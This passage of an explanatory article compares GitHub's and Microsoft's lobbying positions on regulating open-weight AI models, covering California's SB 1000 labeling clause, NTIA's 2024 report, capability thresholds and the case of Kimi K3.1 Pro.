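Copyleft licenses require people who pass on the software to keep it under the same license. The best known, the GNU General Public License (GPL), ends automatically for anyone who breaks its terms, so Kühn considered it irrevocable only for people who comply. It also requires anyone who cannot satisfy both the GPL and their other legal obligations to stop distributing the software. Kühn thought that if a court still found the GPL incompatible with the act, a simple addition to the license would solve the problem.

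Kühn was right that GitHub's account was too simple, since "irrevocable" does not mean that nobody can ever lose their rights. But Kühn's reply does not fully answer GitHub. People lose their rights under the GPL when they break its terms, and those terms normally allow them to remove a labeling feature. If the GPL conflicts with another legal obligation, its conflict clause stops distribution, which is the result GitHub feared. An MIT license with a term forbidding certain changes would no longer let everyone change the software freely, so many people would not call it open source.

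The claim that the dispute was moot is also doubtful. Kühn wrote about language models and Copilot, but the labeling duty does not apply to text. Black Forest Labs had released the weights of one of its image generators, FLUX.1 schnell, under a standard permissive license, although some people might not call it open source without the training data. The bill would also have covered small projects that few people use.

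WITNESS (2026), a civil society group that helps people record and verify video evidence, sided with Kühn in a letter to the bill's sponsor. It argued that labels often disappear after a system leaves its developer's control, and that terminating the license was then the only way to stop a licensee who had removed them. This conflicts with GitHub's point that the act already covered people who modify and deploy a system. That point would have been weak under the old threshold, which exempted anyone with fewer than a million users, but removing the threshold made it much stronger.

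An August commentary, *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, took a position between the two. It accepted Kühn's account of the licenses and noted that amendments in June had limited the clause to "identifiable" licensees, with no duty to monitor them. A developer who published weights for anonymous download would therefore have almost nothing to do. But the ban on sharing copies still relied on developers being able to reach everyone along a chain of downloads, and open source licenses exist to prevent that. The commentary also described a rule, due to start in January 2027, that would bar sites from knowingly offering models that do not add the labels. The rule would cover GitHub, so the company was again defending its own business as well as its users.

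The governor signed SB 1000 on September 30, 2026, after lawmakers rewrote the clause. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a developer who knows that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules now has 72 hours to end the license or send a notice. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and must report back. Developers can therefore keep an irrevocable license and still obey the law, because the duty to stop comes from the state. GitHub had wanted general advice in the documentation to be enough, but a developer who sends a notice must also report the licensee to California's attorney general if it does not comply.

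## Whether the two positions conflict, and how observers explain them

In California, GitHub defended licenses that a developer cannot withdraw once the software is out. Microsoft's plan for government licenses assumed that the developers of the most capable models would keep control of them after release. It looks as if one company was asking for opposite things, but that charge of contradiction depends on three premises:

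1. GitHub and Microsoft speak for one owner.
2. They were talking about the same models.
3. A government license of the kind Microsoft described rules out open release.

### One owner, two sets of lobbyists

Microsoft owns all of GitHub, which Kühn calls "effectively, just a separate division within Microsoft", so Microsoft could have imposed a single position. But on March 27, 2024, the two companies sent separate comments to the same US agency, answering the same questions about open-weight models. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, signed Microsoft's comment, and Linksvayer and Cihon signed GitHub's.

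In their comments, both companies cited the same draft definition of open source AI and the same guidance on releasing models, and both asked the agency to match its terms to those in US export law. The two teams may have coordinated, or simply read the same material because the field is small. Only Microsoft raised the possibility of government licenses, however, so it evidently let GitHub, its subsidiary, argue a different case in public.

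### Which models each proposal covered

The coalition that included GitHub cited GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model that EleutherAI released in 2022, as an example of an open foundation model. The model has about 20 billion weights, and EleutherAI trained it on about 472 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the training took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, about 1/170 of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

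Both proposals would have left EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B largely alone. Microsoft never gave a figure for its threshold, but its example of a highly capable model was GPT-4, which was far more capable than GPT-NeoX-20B, so EleutherAI would almost certainly not have needed a government license. Under the coalition's proposal, EleutherAI could have published the weights without any duties, and would have had to meet the baseline duties only if it put the model into service.

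A badly drawn threshold could change that. In October 2023, a US executive order defined "dual-use" foundation models partly by size, requiring at least tens of billions of weights. GPT-NeoX-20B meets that requirement and is excluded only because the definition also requires strong performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. GitHub (2024) asked the government to specify those tasks and the level of performance required.

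Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is a much harder case. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared its score on a composite index of AI tests with the scores of publicly available closed models. The first closed model to score at least as high had been available for 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no open-weight model had improved on Kimi's score.

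This measures general ability among public models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A regulator would also care more about specific dangers, and Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. A threshold based on hacking ability might therefore place Kimi further from the frontier than its overall score does. Still, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when the model launched in October, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on another index from the same testing company. Microsoft's category of models "at or near" the limit of current ability therefore very likely includes Kimi.

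No open-weight model was that close to the frontier when the two companies published their proposals in 2023. That had changed by July 2024, when Meta released the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model, which was 71 days behind the frontier by Raschka's method. So the proposals mostly covered different models in 2023, and they now overlap on a small but important group.

### What a government license would mean for Kimi K3.1 Pro

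If Moonshot had needed a government license under Microsoft's 2023 scheme, it could have given notice of its training run, assessed the risks and let outside experts test the model. But it could not have published the weights and still met the other conditions, which were to deploy the model only in licensed data centers and to keep monitoring it. Anyone could remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy through further training without Moonshot or a regulator finding out, and the copy would still work after the regulator canceled the license.

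Governments would keep some control, because most people who want to run such a model will rent space in a data center. Kimi K3, on which the new model is based, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A government could forbid the data centers it licenses to run unapproved models. That would probably stop a lot of ordinary commercial use, but not use by a criminal group or a foreign state with its own machines.

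The scheme also needs countries to cooperate, as Microsoft acknowledged. GitHub argued in 2024 that restricting open weights in one country would not prevent the malicious use of models released elsewhere, but would limit lawful use at home. Kimi seems to be a good example, since Moonshot trained it outside the reach of any American or European regulator. GitHub's argument is weaker against an international agreement, which is what Microsoft wanted.

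However, the conflict comes from the conditions attached to the government license, not from licensing itself. A regulator could test a model once and then license the developer to publish the weights. The approval by government evaluators that Smith called for in October 2026 might work like this. Microsoft (2024) had already described its idea more loosely, as "licensing of the model or the environment running it", and the "or" allows for a government license without data center requirements. A regulator would probably still demand more evidence before allowing the weights to be published than before approving a closed product, because it could not reverse the decision.

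GitHub's tiered proposal would have treated Kimi differently. Moonshot sells access to the model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so Kimi is commercially deployed and would be subject to all the duties no matter where the EU's AI Office set its threshold. Moonshot could publish the weights once it had met those duties, including testing and quality management.

In their proposal, EleutherAI, GitHub and the other signatories did not say whether a regulator could stop publication of a model that did badly in the tests, or what a developer should do if it learned that people were misusing a model it could no longer recall. If Moonshot had given Kimi away without selling access, its duties would have depended on a threshold that the coalition did not set.

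The two proposals conflict for a model like Kimi. Microsoft's 2023 conditions would have kept the model's weights private wherever governments could enforce those conditions, while GitHub's would have allowed the developer to release the weights after more testing and paperwork.

### The two comments to NTIA in March 2024

The executive order of October 2023 also called for a report on dual-use models whose weights are widely available. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, was assigned the report and received 332 comments. The comments from Microsoft and GitHub allow the best direct comparison of the two companies, because they answered the same questions on the same day.

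GitHub and Microsoft both said that open weights help competition, research and education, and that outsiders use them to make AI safer. GitHub went further on a few points, such as arguing that foreign censors would have difficulty blocking a model that people can copy. Microsoft put more emphasis on scientific collaboration and on the businesses that build on open projects.

Both also wanted the government to judge open weights by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, books or a search engine. A model that explains something dangerous adds little risk if the explanation is easy to find online.

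They applied this test differently. GitHub thought open weights added no risk from careless use, such as trusting a flawed system to make decisions about others, and might even reduce it because outsiders can inspect the model. It accepted that they added some risk from malicious use, since a developer cannot filter or monitor what happens on someone else's computer. But it argued that states could build powerful models anyway, and that few individuals had the skill to modify one to cause harm. In the long run, it expected society to become more resilient by getting used to the technology.

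That last argument works better for spam or fake images than for weapons. People can learn to distrust a suspicious message, but a single successful biological attack could be catastrophic. Microsoft reasoned that wide distribution mainly makes misuse more likely. But if a highly capable model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the damage might be so great that the government should act however many people had access. For such models, Microsoft suggested government licenses or export restrictions.

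By that reasoning, a closed model with the same abilities would need a government license too, so Microsoft was not proposing a special burden on open developers. However, open developers would find it much harder to meet any condition that continued after release.

Neither company proposed a number for a threshold. Microsoft wanted the relevant agencies to define dangerous capabilities, with the Department of Energy doing so for nuclear risks. It pointed out that small models such as its own Phi-2 could outperform much larger ones, which is a reason not to rely on size or compute. GitHub asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute to say which levels of performance "may weigh against open release". So it accepted that some future model might be too dangerous to publish. It also suggested that developers consider releasing new kinds of models in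 stages.

GitHub's short public summary, *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI*, omits these concessions, so it makes the company look more firmly opposed to limits than it was.

GitHub and Microsoft differed most clearly over restrictions. GitHub wrote that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions on open release, and that regulators should focus on complete AI systems and their uses instead of models. Microsoft agreed with much of this. It warned that regulating open source development directly would be difficult and would probably hamper research, and it mostly recommended voluntary frameworks, international standards and rules for high-risk uses. Only one sentence of Microsoft's 17 pages is about government licenses, which were a central demand in the May 2023 paper. Microsoft had moved a long way toward GitHub's position, at least on open weights.

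NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, published on July 30, 2024, found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. The agency recommended no restrictions on the models then available, but it wanted the government to collect evidence, set thresholds for particular risks, and be ready to limit access if the risks grew.

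GitHub got what it had asked for on existing models. The report also left room for the kind of intervention Microsoft had described, although NTIA did not recommend government licenses. NTIA wanted the government to track, among other things, how long open models take to match closed ones, which Raschka later measured. A short delay gives governments little time to learn from a closed model's dangers before anyone can download something similar. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models.

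### Explanations for the difference

Almost nobody seems to have compared the two companies' proposals in print. Kühn and WITNESS criticized GitHub's lobbying in California without discussing Microsoft's plan for government licenses, and opponents of such licensing have generally criticized the large AI companies without mentioning GitHub. The explanations below therefore come from more general criticisms or the companies' own statements, none of which compared the two proposals.

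The most hostile explanation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often by making it expensive for rivals to compete. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source. He thought they were spreading fear of human extinction to win laws that would damage open source.

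Ng did not single out Microsoft, but the charge fits some of the facts. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and was well placed to sell access to the licensed data centers that its scheme would have required developers to use. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that developers would have several vendors to choose from or could qualify to run their own data centers, but few could afford to run their own. Part of the motive appears in GitHub's comment to NTIA, where GitHub argued that open models drive down prices by competing with closed models that companies sell as a service.

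In Microsoft's defense, the licensing scheme would have covered its own data centers and OpenAI's models, but not most small developers. Microsoft also publishes open-weight models and can earn money by hosting other companies' models.

That defense holds for small developers, but it is much weaker for well-funded rivals such as Meta and Moonshot, which competed mainly by publishing weights that Microsoft's conditions would have kept private.

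Another possibility is that Microsoft gained from both policies. It could afford government licenses for its most capable models, while an open source exemption would protect GitHub and the smaller models that Microsoft gives away. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes a general version of this risk, in which firms restructure their work as open source projects to avoid duties under the AI Act. But Microsoft may well have benefited from both policies without planning them together. Its May 2023 paper contains no exemption for open source developers, and it would have been the obvious place for one if the policies had been planned as a pair.

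GitHub explains its position more simply, describing itself as the home for all developers and saying it has represented the open source community. Its users had reason to worry, since even under the final AI Act, researchers who publish code and models alongside their papers on sites like GitHub may be liable, according to *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025). GitHub made its main arguments before Microsoft proposed government licenses, so it can hardly have invented them to balance its owner's position.

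Kühn denies that GitHub speaks for this community. He accuses both companies of a long campaign against copyleft licenses and calls GitHub's defense of irrevocable open source licenses disingenuous. GitHub also advised NTIA that services that make models easy to run should get close scrutiny. This advice was convenient for GitHub, which noted that it did not offer open models in that form. None of this makes GitHub's concern for users false, but those users disagree among themselves, and GitHub tends to support the ones whose interests match its own.

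The two positions also fit together fairly well as tiers, with light duties for most open source developers and strict rules for a few highly capable models. Microsoft said it wanted to spare the wider ecosystem, and GitHub accepted extra duties above a threshold. This explains most of the apparent contradiction in 2023 but leaves open what the strict rules should allow. The EU adopted two tiers without requiring government licenses, and developers in the upper tier may still publish their models' weights.
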